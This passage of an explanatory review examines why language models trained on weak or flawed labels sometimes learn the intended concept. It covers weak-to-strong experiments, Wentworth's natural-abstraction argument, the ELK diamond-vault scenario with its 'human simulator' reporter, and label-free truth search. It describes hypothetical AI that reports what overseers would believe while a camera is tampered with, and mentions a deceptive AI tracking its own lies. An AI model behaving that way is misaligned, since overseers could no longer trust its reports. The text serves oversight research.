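# Salience of intended concepts in pretrained models as an explanation of benign generalization

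## What needs explaining, and the proposed explanation

Language models often learn what a person meant by a set of training labels even when the labels are few, too easy or partly wrong. A model shows benign generalization when it behaves as intended on cases that the labels missed or got wrong. One proposed explanation is salience, which is roughly how prominent and accessible a concept is inside the model before it is trained for the task. If a model already has a prominent concept of a correct answer, the labels only have to single out that concept among the model's many others, without having to teach it.

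The explanation depends on the two stages in which developers build these models. In pretraining, they train a network to predict a very large body of text. The resulting pretrained model can continue a document but has not been trained on any particular task. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of examples labelled by a supervisor, which may be a person or, in many experiments, a weaker model standing in for one.

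### A student more accurate than its teacher

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) provides a clear example. It turns SciQ, a collection of science questions, into a true-or-false task. The model is given a question and a proposed answer, and must reply 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. In one item, the question is what forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain, and the proposed answer is "acid snow". Right and wrong answers are equally common, so guessing scores 50 percent.

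The team first fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on correct labels for half of the training items, then had it label the other half. GPT-2 scored only 64.7 percent on the test items, so about a third of its labels must have been wrong. The team then fine-tuned Qwen-14B, a far larger model, on those labels alone, and it scored 77.9 percent.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave this effect its name and found it in nearly every setting they tried. (A sister effect, easy-to-hard generalization, appears when researchers train a model on correctly labelled easy cases and it then does well on hard ones.) They also introduced the usual yardstick, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

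$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels, which was 93.4 percent for Qwen-14B on SciQ. The PGR is (77.9 − 64.7) / (93.4 − 64.7), or about 0.46. A student that is as accurate as its supervisor gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1. Values below 0 and above 1 also occur.

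PGR needs careful interpretation when the supervisor is already good, because its denominator is then small and a slight change in the student's accuracy can shift it noticeably. With a better teacher, Qwen-1.8B at 83.8 percent accuracy, Lang and colleagues got a student at 88.1 percent and a PGR of 0.45. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, ran the same pair of models on the same task and got 88.6 percent and 0.495, so a difference of half a percentage point in accuracy corresponded to a difference of 0.045 in PGR.

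The effect is also sometimes very weak. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, GPT-2 scored 64.9 percent, making it about as good a teacher as it had been on SciQ. The student, Qwen-14B, had a ceiling of 89.9 percent but reached only 65.9 percent, a PGR of 0.04. A satisfactory explanation has to account for the results on both datasets.

### Why the result is puzzling

Fine-tuning adjusts the model so that its outputs match the labels, with no separate signal for truth. At least two rules would match the labels to some degree. The rule "say whether the answer is correct" matches about 65 percent of GPT-2's labels, and "say what GPT-2 would say" matches all of them. Correctness is the intended concept, the property that the supervisor is supposed to convey. Agreement with GPT-2 is a competing concept, another property that fits the labels at least nearly as well.

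A little arithmetic shows how lopsided the contest is. Imagine a Bayesian reasoner who weighs the hypothesis that the labels copy GPT-2 against the hypothesis that they report the truth with random slips at GPT-2's error rate, *e*. After *n* labels,

$$\log_2\frac{P(\text{copy}\mid\text{labels})}{P(\text{truth}\mid\text{labels})} = \log_2\frac{P(\text{copy})}{P(\text{truth})} + n\,H(e),$$

where $H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. At an error rate of 0.353 each label is worth about 0.94 bits in favour of copying. A thousand labels multiply the odds by more than $2^{900}$, so truth can win only if the prior leans at least that far the other way.

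Such a prior may be reasonable. GPT-2 has more than a hundred million parameters, and a full account of its mistakes might well take more than 900 bits unless the strong model already represents them. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, interprets the effect the same way. It argues that the labels are better evidence for the weak model's heuristics than for the truth, but that the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. The group also concludes that weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student not fully succeeding at the task its trainers set, since perfect imitation would give a PGR of 0.

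Burns and colleagues point out that a weak model's errors depend on the item. A model like GPT-2 tends to fail on the same sorts of question, so its mistakes form a pattern that a student can learn. Averaging out noise would correct random mistakes but not these consistent ones.

A 2025 blog post, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, examines the misprint comparison more closely. A student might fail to copy its teacher because none of its hypotheses matches the teacher exactly. Suppose the weak model is evenly divided between "this coin always lands heads" and "this coin always lands tails", and someone draws labels from it one at a time. The labels will look like the tosses of a fair coin. A strong model that contains both of these hypotheses need not contain the hypothesis of a fair coin, and without it cannot reproduce the labels exactly. This explains why the student might fail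 to imitate the teacher, but not why it would do better. A reader who cannot predict the misprints in a textbook might still treat them as noise and make just as many of their own. The post adds that a strong enough student with enough labels should eventually copy the teacher, and Burns and colleagues agree that with unlimited data naive training should bring the PGR down to zero.

### Four claims in one explanation

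Burns and colleagues proposed that the supervisor's labels teach the strong model nothing new and merely "elicit what the strong model already knows". Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, restate the idea as eliciting latent knowledge rather than instilling new capabilities. This explanation combines several hypotheses that can be tested separately.

Activations are the numbers that a network computes in its intermediate layers as it processes a text. Researchers treat the activations at one layer as a vector, *h*, and can train a simple classifier called a linear probe on such vectors. The probe computes $\hat{y} = g(w \cdot h + b)$, where *g* turns the score into a prediction. Training sets only *w* and *b*, leaving the model unchanged. A concept has a linear representation if a single direction *w* separates the cases that have the concept from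 those that lack it.

The claims are these:

1. Presence: the pretrained model represents the intended concept.
2. Prominence: it represents the intended concept more prominently than the competing ones.
3. Selection: among the concepts that fit the labels tolerably well, fine-tuning picks the most prominent.
4. Linearity: the representation of the intended concept is linear.

Presence is the easiest to establish, but it explains very little. A large model that reads SciQ items may represent whether the answer is correct, whether it sounds technical, whether it shares words with the question, and what a weak pupil would guess. If it represents all of these, the presence of correctness is as compatible with a student that copies its teacher's mistakes as with one that corrects them. Moreover, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that a probe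 can recover information left over from an earlier step that the model's later computation never uses.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, showed experimentally that a feature can be present in a model without being prominent. They pretrained twelve versions of the language model RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words, and added the public version, which had seen about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each on sentences that a grammatical rule and a surface rule sorted identically. In one task, every sentence labeled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" (the grammatical rule) and had "the" somewhere before "a" (the surface rule). Then they tested the models on sentences where the two rules disagreed. They had first used control tasks with unambiguous labels to check which models could represent which features, and excluded the cases that failed.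 Models with little pretraining passed the grammatical controls but still followed the surface rule. Only the 30-billion-word model followed the grammatical rule with any regularity. Both kinds of model represented the grammatical feature, so its presence cannot explain why they followed different rules.

The result therefore depends on how salient the intended concept is compared with the alternatives, and the SciQ case may be a favorable one. Little in Qwen-14B's pretraining would have led it to form a concept of how a fine-tuned GPT-2 gets questions about acid rain wrong. Human supervisors are different, because the text that models learn from is full of people being wrong in characteristic ways. Burns and colleagues call this problem imitation saliency and list it among the main reasons their experiments may make the method look better than it is. A future model may represent "what a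 human would say" (the concept that a human simulator follows) just as prominently as the truth.

The selection claim needs a qualification, because prominence alone does not determine the outcome. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) found that the outcome depends on both the relative ease of extracting each feature and the evidence in the training data. In the simplest experiment, a small network read strings of ten numbers. A target feature fixed the label, and a decoy, the presence of the number 2, usually accompanied it. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which was about as easy to detect as the decoy, the network learned to disregard the decoy once 0.1 percent of the training examples contained the decoy without the target. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, which was roughly a thousand times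 as hard to extract, the network failed to disregard the decoy even with a large share of such examples. Language models fine-tuned on artificial grammar tasks followed the same trend. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), as its title indicates, finds the same bias in training by reward.

Prominence and evidence trade off, then. In weak-to-strong training the evidence favours the supervisor's errors, so a modest lead in prominence will not do.

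The explanation could do without linearity more easily than any of its other claims. A concept might be prominent without lying along one direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the two properties and cites work in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, linear probes trained on correct labels averaged 72 percent accuracy, while full fine-tuning on correct labels averaged 82 percent, so the models' final activations did not represent most of these tasks in fully linear form. Researchers prefer linear probes mostly for a practical reason. As *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) observes, a sufficiently powerful probe can learn to solve the task itself, whatever the representation contains, and a linear probe is unlikely to do so. Awano and Suzuki's theory makes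 a weaker assumption than linearity, that pretraining has narrowed the concept down to a small subspace of directions. Training on the weak labels then finds the concept within that subspace.

Even if all of these claims hold, elicitation may not explain the whole gain. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tries to separate the sources of the gain, using twelve pairs of models and fifteen tasks. It compares the student with a copy of the strong model fine-tuned on correct labels. On items that the copy got right and the weak supervisor got wrong, the student was correct 71.9 percent of the time, which fits elicitation. But on items that the supervisor got right and the copy got wrong, the student was still correct 42.2 percent of the time, and the researchers conclude that the supervisor also passes on knowledge of its own. Some of that second figure may be due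 to chance, since two fine-tuning runs of the same model will disagree on hard items anyway, but it seems unlikely that all of it is.

### Measuring salience

Burns and colleagues put "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" on their list of open problems. Researchers have since had several measures to choose from, some of them from older work:

- Probe accuracy: how well a linear probe on the frozen model recovers the concept.
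- Prompting: how well the model applies the concept after a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights.
- Ease of extraction: how few bits it takes to communicate the concept's labels to someone who has the model's representations, a quantity known as minimum description length.
- Size of change: how little fine-tuning must alter the model before it applies the concept.
- Label-free discovery: which concept a method finds first when it has no labels at all.

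Different measures of salience need not agree. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that needs no human labels. It searches for a set of labels each of which the pretrained model can predict from all the others, subject to simple rules such as that two different answers to one question cannot both be true. For truthfulness and the correctness of mathematical solutions, fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on correct ones. The paper also tests the method on the preferences of an invented judge who favors any poem that mentions the sun. Asked only which of two poems was better, the method did no better than guessing. A 70-billion-parameter model can surely tell whether a poem contains the word "sun", and a probe for it would presumably score very well. But the model had no reason to connect the word with quality,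 so on this measure a concept's salience depends on how the task is described. EleutherAI notes a related risk that a student retrained repeatedly on its own labels might settle on whatever function is most salient to it, even if that function is unrelated to the original task.

The choice of measure matters because salience can explain the outcome only if it is measured independently of it. This means measuring the salience of both concepts before fine-tuning and using the results to predict which one the model will learn. Someone who instead sees Qwen-14B learn to be correct, infers that correctness must have been salient, and then cites that salience as the cause is reasoning in a circle. They could have given the same explanation if the student had copied every mistake.

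Lovering and colleagues did roughly this for pairs of features. They obtained each description length by training the whole network on data labelled for that one feature, so their measure does not quite describe the untouched model. But it is independent of the ambiguous training whose result it predicts, so the explanation is not circular. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) examines networks before any training and finds that their representations can already be used to predict, with little compute, which features a network will use.

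Measuring salience after fine-tuning would mislead even an honest investigator, because fine-tuning changes salience. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on weak labels and then fitted linear probes using correct labels. The probes averaged 78 percent accuracy, compared with 72 percent for probes fitted to the pretrained models. A probe fitted after fine-tuning therefore partly measures the effect of the training it was supposed to explain.

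Measuring salience beforehand also has a drawback. To tell the salience of truth from the salience of the supervisor's opinion, an investigator needs cases where the two differ and needs to know the right answer in each. SciQ has an answer key, but researchers wanted weak-to-strong training for questions that no supervisor can reliably judge, and those have no answer key.

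## Arguments made before the experiments

When Burns and colleagues published their weak-to-strong experiments in 2023, researchers had been arguing for about three years over whether labels would teach a capable model the truth or the opinions of whoever wrote them. With few measurements available, they argued from what a good predictor must represent and from how much information it takes to specify one rule rather than another. In one of the arguments below, the labels have roughly a one in ten chance of pointing to the right thing. In another, even perfect labels might not be enough, and the last is a proposal to do largely without labels.

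### A proxy for the proxy

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth considers whether ordinary machine learning might produce a system that pursues human values without anyone having worked out how to specify them. His argument starts from a model that predicts the world by simulating every molecule in it. The simulation includes humans, so it contains all the information about their values. But nobody could use it to tell a good outcome from a bad one without first finding out which patterns of molecules amount to a person valuing something. Wentworth calls this missing piece the embedding. On this view, a model with enough predictive power will contain the intended concept, and the only difficulty is whether the concept is prominent in it.

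A simulation that tracks every molecule can contain trees without any part of it standing for "tree". Neural networks trained to predict do have such a part, often a single neuron or one direction in the activations of a few neurons, across a range of designs and datasets. Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a concept that summarizes the facts about a thing that are relevant far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a birch doesn't matter to someone across the field, because noise in between wipes out that information. Unlike the simulation, a network with limited capacity can't track every molecule, so it needs such summaries to predict anything at a distance. Different networks should therefore settle on roughly the same ones.

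Human values are less obviously natural abstractions. The argument that they are is that "human" is as natural a concept as "tree", and that one part of the information it summarizes is what humans value, much as one part of the information about a tree is how it branches. Wentworth put the chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple embedding of human values at about 70 percent. In later comments, he was confident only that the inputs to human values (trees, cars, other people) are natural abstractions, because values differ between cultures far more than ideas of what counts as a tree. This doubt weakens the case for human values more than it weakens the salience explanation of a factual task like SciQ.

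One reviewer of *Alignment By Default* thought that a concept's naturalness comes in degrees and depends on the learner as well as on the world. People can form the concept "head or thumb but no other body part", but it would be among the last to occur to them. The reviewer compared labels to pointing. If a stranger with whom you share no language points at two power outlets in turn, you will assume he means power outlets rather than places to keep a screwdriver away from. Two examples are enough because the first concept is so much more prominent than the second.

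Any data about what people want, including labels, is at best a proxy for what they want, because some process of asking, clicking or rating produced it. A learner that fits the data perfectly has learned that process, which competes with the intended concept. Wentworth hopes that a learner with access to a pretrained network's ready-made model of human values can score well by using that model "as a proxy for our proxy". For this to work, the labels must be good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal how people collected them. He adds that there may be no level of label quality that meets both conditions.

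A rough calculation shows what it depends on. Take the imaginary Bayesian reasoner from the previous section, and suppose that, given everything in the pretrained model, it takes $K$ bits to specify the intended concept and $K_P$ bits to specify the process behind the labels. (Fewer bits mean a more prominent concept.) The labels depart from the intended concept at rate $e$, in a pattern that the process fully explains. An unrelated concept agrees with half the labels, so each label gives the intended concept a lead of $1-H(e)$ bits over it, and there are about $2^K$ such rivals to beat. Meanwhile each label gives the process a lead of $H(e)$ bits over the intended concept. After $n$ labels the intended concept is ahead of them all if

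$$\frac{K}{1-H(e)} \;<\; n \;<\; \frac{K_P-K}{H(e)}.$$

Let $K$ be 20 bits and $K_P$ be 1,000 bits. At an error rate of 10 percent, the window runs from about 38 labels to about 2,090. At GPT-2's error rate on SciQ, it runs from about 316 to about 1,046. If the labeling process takes only 100 bits to specify, because the pretrained model already has a good model of whoever wrote the labels, the window at 10 percent ends at about 171 labels, and at GPT-2's error rate there is no window. A window exists only if $K_P(1-H(e)) > K$. For labels as bad as GPT-2's, this means the process must take more than about sixteen times as many bits to specify as the intended concept.

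Real training is not Bayesian inference, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real model. Wentworth imagines data so noisy that the learner never identifies the process that produced it. Only random errors have this effect, because consistent errors like GPT-2's are evidence about that process.

He expected most training objectives in use to fall outside the window, because they are so far from human values that a little data is enough to tell the two apart. He hoped developers would try many objectives and keep the systems that seemed to behave well. This risks selecting for systems that look right to the developers, which is the same proxy problem. He put the chance of success at 10 to 20 percent if human values have a simple embedding. Multiplying by the 70 percent chance of such an embedding gives 7 to 14 percent. His own overall estimate was about 10 percent in the short term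 and perhaps half that in the long term.

A reader raised the objection that matters most for language models. The reader argued that a system that predicts people extremely well will have a concept of human values, but also a separate concept of what each group of people says about values. If the labels are things that people said, these other concepts will fit the labels better than the concept of human values does, and because there are so many, at least one is likely to fit very well. Wentworth agreed. He replied that this was why he expected the scheme to fail more often than not, even if he was right about natural abstractions, and that his estimate of 10 to 20 percent came mostly from this problem.

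The number of such concepts matters less than the reader supposed. If the model represents the opinions of a thousand groups equally prominently, specifying one of them takes about ten more bits. At an error rate of 10 percent, the better fit makes up for those extra bits within 22 labels. The objection therefore keeps most of its strength even if the model represents only one group's opinions, provided that group wrote the labels.

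The objection also applies to concepts other than values. A good plastic tree can fool a person who sorts things into trees and non-trees, so a network will predict that person's labels better by representing the fallible sorting procedure than by representing real trees. Natural abstraction explains why a network would have the concept of a tree, but it gives no reason to think that labels from a fallible sorter will select that concept over the concept of what the sorter would call a tree. The reader who raised the objection suggested finding the concepts of what people say and temporarily removing them from the model, reasoning that they might be easier to locate than the values themselves.

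### The diamond and the camera

A year later, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, described a hypothetical case in which the problem remains even though the labels contain no mistakes. An AI system protects a diamond in a vault by operating defenses that are too complicated for people to follow. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes the current camera view and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People watch the predicted video and judge whether the diamond looks safe, and the system carries out a plan that looks good to them. However, some plans look good only because they end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a doctored camera.

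To predict such a video correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering. The proposal is therefore to train a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can supply reliable answers only in simple cases, where they can follow everything that happens. The hope is for easy-to-hard generalization, in which a reporter trained on those cases answers just as honestly in cases that nobody can check.

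At least two kinds of reporter would pass the training. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. To make the difference exact, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing what depends on what. The predictor's net might have a variable for the contents of every point in space, while the person's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator computes the person's variable from the predictor's variables by searching the points in space for the diamond. The human simulator ignores those variables, feeds the predicted video to a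 copy of the person's net, and reports what that net infers.

People answer every training question correctly, so the two reporters give the same answers in training and have the same training error. They differ only when the tampering is too clever for a person to notice. In the GPT-2 puzzle, the labels favored imitation because a third of them were wrong. This problem goes further, because the labels do not favor the truth even though all of them are right.

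A single wrong label would break the tie in favor of the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues treat this as the lesser difficulty. If something else about the training favors the direct translator, that preference can outweigh a few errors. A reporter that needs only 10,000 examples, for instance, can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. They also suggest penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better, so that the reporter need not copy every arbitrary human choice. The preference for the direct translator is equivalent to a lead in prominence in the calculation above, and enough errors would likewise outweigh it.

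Harder training questions help less than one might expect. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the onlookers, and afterwards supplies the true answer. The camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an onlooker considers numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the onlooker gets this case wrong, but one that checks all hundred flaws using only human reasoning gets it right. That second reporter will later fail on an attack that depends on physics no person understands.

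*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the bad reporter need not aim to please anybody, despite what the name "human simulator" suggests. On this account, it reasons for itself, about as well as people do, when it could have looked up the answer in the predictor. With flawless labels, "work out the answer" may even be a simpler aim than "predict what people think", which involves an extra step. The more human biases show in the labels, the more likely the model is to learn to predict people instead. The distinction matters to an experimenter because a reporter that predicts people reproduces their mistakes, while one that reasons for itself makes its own mistakes on hard questions.

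### Which rule is simpler?

When two rules fit the training data equally well, the training procedure's bias determines which one is learned, and the bias usually proposed is toward simplicity. Simplicity seems at first to favor the honest rule, the direct translator, because it only has to specify how each human concept corresponds to something in the predictor. The human simulator has to specify the concepts, all the relations among them, and a way of drawing conclusions from them.

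Christiano and colleagues answer that the complexity of the human simulator depends only on the human, while the complexity of the direct translator depends on how much the predictor's description of the world differs from a human's. They see no obvious limit to that difference. If the predictor describes a room in terms of molecules, then atoms, then fields, the rule for counting the people in it grows longer at each step, until it is longer than a rule that copies the human.

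One argument uses an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each large block, and have names for a handful of objects with characteristic sizes and movements. A direct translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the objects. A human simulator has to store only how the objects behave, which takes less and less space by comparison as the objects get larger. For large enough objects, the human simulator is the simpler program.

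Penalizing slow reporters does not reliably favor those that look up the answer either, although looking it up sounds quicker than simulating a person's reasoning. Suppose a robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and will go through with the theft only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, what people will believe is settled, but whether the theft will happen is not. A reporter under pressure to answer early can stop at that point and report that the diamond is safe.

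The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for ways of favoring the direct translator and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups about 90 percent of them into families and gives a counterexample to each family. One family penalizes abrupt changes in answers. In the supporting example, a series of thieves raise a screen in front of the camera, each twice as fast as the last, until one screen goes up between two frames of the video. The world is almost the same as in the previous attempt, yet the human simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe", so the penalty should favor the direct translator. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its description of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" changes such a description very little but can change the world it describes a great deal, so the direct translator's answers change abruptly.

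These counterexamples show only that failure is possible. That is enough for Christiano and colleagues, who want a method that works however the predictor reasons. But the counterexamples don't show how likely failure is in any actual network, and they depend on translation being complicated. If a network represents the truth of a statement along a single direction, translating takes one vector and a threshold, and few dishonest rules will be shorter than that. Christiano and colleagues themselves identify the hard cases as those where a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals.

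The most relevant part of the report for language models may be an appendix. The comparison so far has counted a complete model of a person toward the complexity of the human simulator. But a predictor of a world with people in it already has such a model, and the reporter may be able to reuse it. A network pretrained on human writing almost certainly has one. If the reporter can reuse it, both rules are short, because each only has to point to something already in the network, and simplicity favors whichever concept is easier to point to. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* mentions the same possibility, that a predictor's record of what humans think could be easier to translate than its record of the world. Christiano and colleagues set this case aside because they expect the reporter that models people from scratch to be harder to rule out. That order makes sense for someone who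 wants a guarantee, but it leaves open how the two concepts compare in the models people actually train, and the salience explanation depends on that comparison.

### A short list of truth-like features

Collin Burns, later the first author of the weak-to-strong experiments, took a more hopeful view in December 2022. He wanted a way to find out what a model believes that would still work once models knew more than people, and that therefore depended as little as possible on human labels. He and his coauthors had just introduced contrast-consistent search, a method of searching for truth in a model's activations without labels.

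Like Wentworth, he expects a model to represent truth because doing so helps it predict text. Accurate passages tend to continue accurately, so a model that represents whether a text has been true so far will predict the rest better, just as it does by representing whether a review is favorable. Truth also has a structure that few other properties share. If a statement is true, its negation is false, and a search for truth in the model can use this without labels showing which of the two is true.

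Burns raised three worries about his own proposal. The least serious was that the method did not yet work reliably, which he saw as a problem for further engineering.

Burns took more seriously the possibility that a model could have better beliefs than any person's and never connect them with sentences. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, plays at a superhuman level but cannot express what it has learned in words. Burns answered with a thought experiment in which a highly capable language model is given a series of questions that no person can answer, each followed by the correct answer, and then a new question of the same kind. A good predictor should continue the pattern and answer correctly if it can. To do so, it has to recognize that the text so far has been true, even though no person could have told. If the model does not do this unprompted, a suitable prompt or a small change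 in its training might get it to. Burns put the chance that the model would do this, with or without such help, at about 75 to 80 percent. A researcher working on the vault problem replied that the chance was better than even, at least for some time after models pass human level.

The remaining worry was the competing concept. A model trained on human text will also represent what a human would say, and that too is consistent, or nearly so. A search for consistent features might find it and stop. Burns's reply has four steps:

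1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. Whether a statement is true is often useful for prediction, and so is whether people would think it true. Whether Bill Gates in particular would think it true hardly ever is.
2. A search can list these features, for instance by finding one and then looking for another that is uncorrelated with it.
3. The model's own belief is on the list.
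4. A few bits of information therefore pick it out, and no human labels are necessary to supply them.

He had between one and three bits in mind, and thought that even ten, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would not change the situation much. He proposed getting them from questions that only a superhuman model could answer. On those questions, the feature for human opinion should be near 50 percent, since people do not know the answers, while the feature for the model's belief should be far from 50 percent. He also considered that a model might represent what a deceptive AI would say, and that feature would be far from 50 percent too. An AI that lies deliberately has to keep track of when it is lying, so its lies should be easier to predict from the activations behind its own answers than from those behind the honest ones.

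The first step drew the most pointed criticism. Suppose a model stores each of $d$ facts along its own axis, with statement $i$ at $e_i$ and its negation at $-e_i$. If every entry of a direction $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, then for each fact, $\theta\cdot x$ is $+1$ at one of these two points and $-1$ at the other. All $2^d$ such directions are perfectly consistent, but only one is right about every fact. Identifying it takes $d$ bits, one per fact, which amounts to labeling them all.

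The critic did not think that real networks store facts in this way, but did expect them to store facts in groups, such as those that one political party accepts and the other denies. Forty independent groups can be combined in $2^{40}$ ways, about a trillion, and a search for consistency would accept any of these combinations as the truth. Another participant replied that a network cannot contain more features than its parameters can encode. Both may be right, because the reply counted the groups a network stores, while the critic counted their combinations. A trillion candidates are too many to list, but a little information might still be enough to find the truth, since forty well-chosen labels could single out one combination.

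The test for human opinion depends on people being unsure of what they do not know, but they are often sure and wrong. On a popular misconception, the feature for human opinion will be as confident as the feature for truth. The test also requires someone to identify in advance questions that the model can answer and people cannot. Burns thought that the models of 2022 might represent nothing beyond what a human would say is true, in which case an experiment on them could succeed completely and still find only human opinion.

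His exchange with the researcher from the vault problem showed that the two sides agreed on much. The researcher thought that whether a method used labels mattered less than whether the model represented truth along a single direction. If it did, honesty would be a simpler rule than nearly every way of cheating, so either a few labels or a search without labels would be enough to find the direction. If it did not, both approaches would struggle.

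### What each argument predicts

Wentworth's window implies that if an experimenter trains a strong model on more and more labels from a fallible supervisor, the model's accuracy will first rise above the supervisor's and later fall back toward it, sooner if the errors follow a pattern than if they are random. Christiano and colleagues give reason to expect the same decline. Their argument also suggests that even if every label were correct, the model could still fail on questions harder than those in the training set, so a test on questions of the same difficulty could miss the failure.

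The choice of supervisor should also matter. If the pretrained model already represents the supervisor's opinions, the competing concept takes few bits to specify, and the window is narrow or absent. An experiment with human labels on questions where people are reliably wrong should therefore be a much harder test than one with GPT-2 as the supervisor.

The arguments lead to different predictions about scale. Natural abstraction suggests that better predictors will have cleaner concepts, though they will also have a better model of whoever wrote the labels. Under the vault problem, honest generalization could improve with scale and then fail at a size nobody can predict, as the model's representation of the world diverges from the human one. Burns's argument implies instead that truth and human opinion should become easier to separate as models surpass us, because a model with no more than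 human knowledge gains little from representing the two separately.

A search without labels would test his argument most directly. He expects it to find a handful of consistent features, including one whose predictions become less confident on questions that people cannot answer and another whose predictions stay confident. If his critic is right, each new search that excludes the features already found will find another that is just as consistent.

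## Mathematical models of why a prominent concept is learned first

The arguments above mostly compare concepts by how much information it takes to specify them. But models are trained by gradient descent, which favors whatever reduces the error fastest, and a concept that accounts for a large share of a model's activations can reduce it quickly. Several groups have proved theorems about weak-to-strong generalization on this basis. Most of these theorems assume that the supervisor's errors are not themselves a prominent concept, so this section starts with a case where they are.

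### Truth and approval in a two-feature model

In an invented example, each case has a true answer $t$ and a rater's verdict $r$, both either +1 or −1. They agree on 90 percent of cases, so their correlation is $c = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Every training label equals $r$. The student's inputs are two features, $s_t t$ and $s_r r$, where the scales $s_t$ and $s_r$ represent salience. Its output is a weighted sum of these features, $ut + vr$, where the effective weights $u$ and $v$ are the raw weights times the scales.

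Both weights start at zero. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on half the squared error, $\tfrac12 E[(ut + vr - r)^2]$. The effective weights then change over time at the rates

$$\dot u = s_t^2\,(c - u - cv), \qquad \dot v = s_r^2\,(1 - cu - v).$$

The scales are squared because a larger feature has a larger gradient on its raw weight, and each change in that weight also has more effect on the output.

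Where truth and rater disagree, $r = -t$ and the output is $(u - v)t$. The student therefore follows the truth on these cases only while $u$ exceeds $v$. At the start, $u$ grows at the rate $s_t^2 c$ and $v$ at the rate $s_r^2$, so truth takes the lead only if

$$\frac{s_t}{s_r} > \frac{1}{\sqrt c} \approx 1.12.$$

If truth is not ahead at the start, it never gets ahead. For example, when both scales are 1, $u - v$ equals $e^{-0.2T} - 1$ at time $T$, which is negative for all $T > 0$.

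With $s_t = 3$ and $s_r = 1$, the truth has the larger weight at first. Its weight $u$ peaks at 0.66 at time 0.36, when the rater's weight $v$ is only 0.17. But the truth cannot account for the labels the rater got wrong, so $v$ keeps growing, and $u$ shrinks because there is less left for it to explain. The two weights meet at 0.45 at time 1.58, and from then on the student follows the rater. At that moment its accuracy drops from 100 to 90 percent and the PGR drops from 1 to 0. The training error is little help in predicting this drop, because it has already fallen by 89 percent when the weights cross.

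More prominence for the truth does surprisingly little to postpone the crossing. However large $s_t$ becomes, the crossing comes no later than about

$$\frac{\ln(1+c)}{s_r^2\,(1-c^2)},$$

which is 1.63 here, barely later than 1.58. Halving the prominence of the rater's verdict, on the other hand, makes this limit four times as long. A better rater also helps, since at 99 percent agreement the limit is about 17. If $s_r$ is zero, so that the student cannot represent the verdict at all, $u$ settles at 0.8 and the student follows the truth forever. Once truth has a clear lead, then, what matters most is how prominent the competing concept is in absolute terms.

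The less accurate the labels are, the more prominent truth must be to be learned first. If the student represented GPT-2's opinions on SciQ (64.7 percent correct) as a single feature, truth would need to be at least 1.84 times as prominent as that feature to take even a temporary lead.

Developers can also penalize large weights (ridge regression) instead of stopping training early. Adding $\tfrac{\beta}{2}$ times the sum of the squared raw weights to the loss gives the same threshold of 1.12 in this example. Above that threshold, a strong enough penalty keeps the student favoring truth permanently. Any $\beta$ above 0.52 is enough when the scales are 3 and 1, but no penalty is strong enough when they are equal.

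The measure that predicts whether the student learns truth or approval is how little the weights have to change before the student applies each concept. A linear probe would not predict this, because neither feature contains noise and the probe would read both with 100 percent accuracy at any scale.

### A pull toward the truth

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models pretraining as the discovery of one prominent direction. The inputs are random vectors in $d$ dimensions that vary equally in every direction except the spike $v$, along which they vary more. The correct answer to an input $x$ is $f(v_*\cdot x)$, where $v_*$ is the direction of the true concept and $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The supervisor labels the inputs with $f(v_{\text{weak}}\cdot x)$, where $v_{\text{weak}}$ is a slightly wrong direction. The alignment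 coefficient $\rho = |v\cdot v_*|$ measures how closely the spike matches the true direction.

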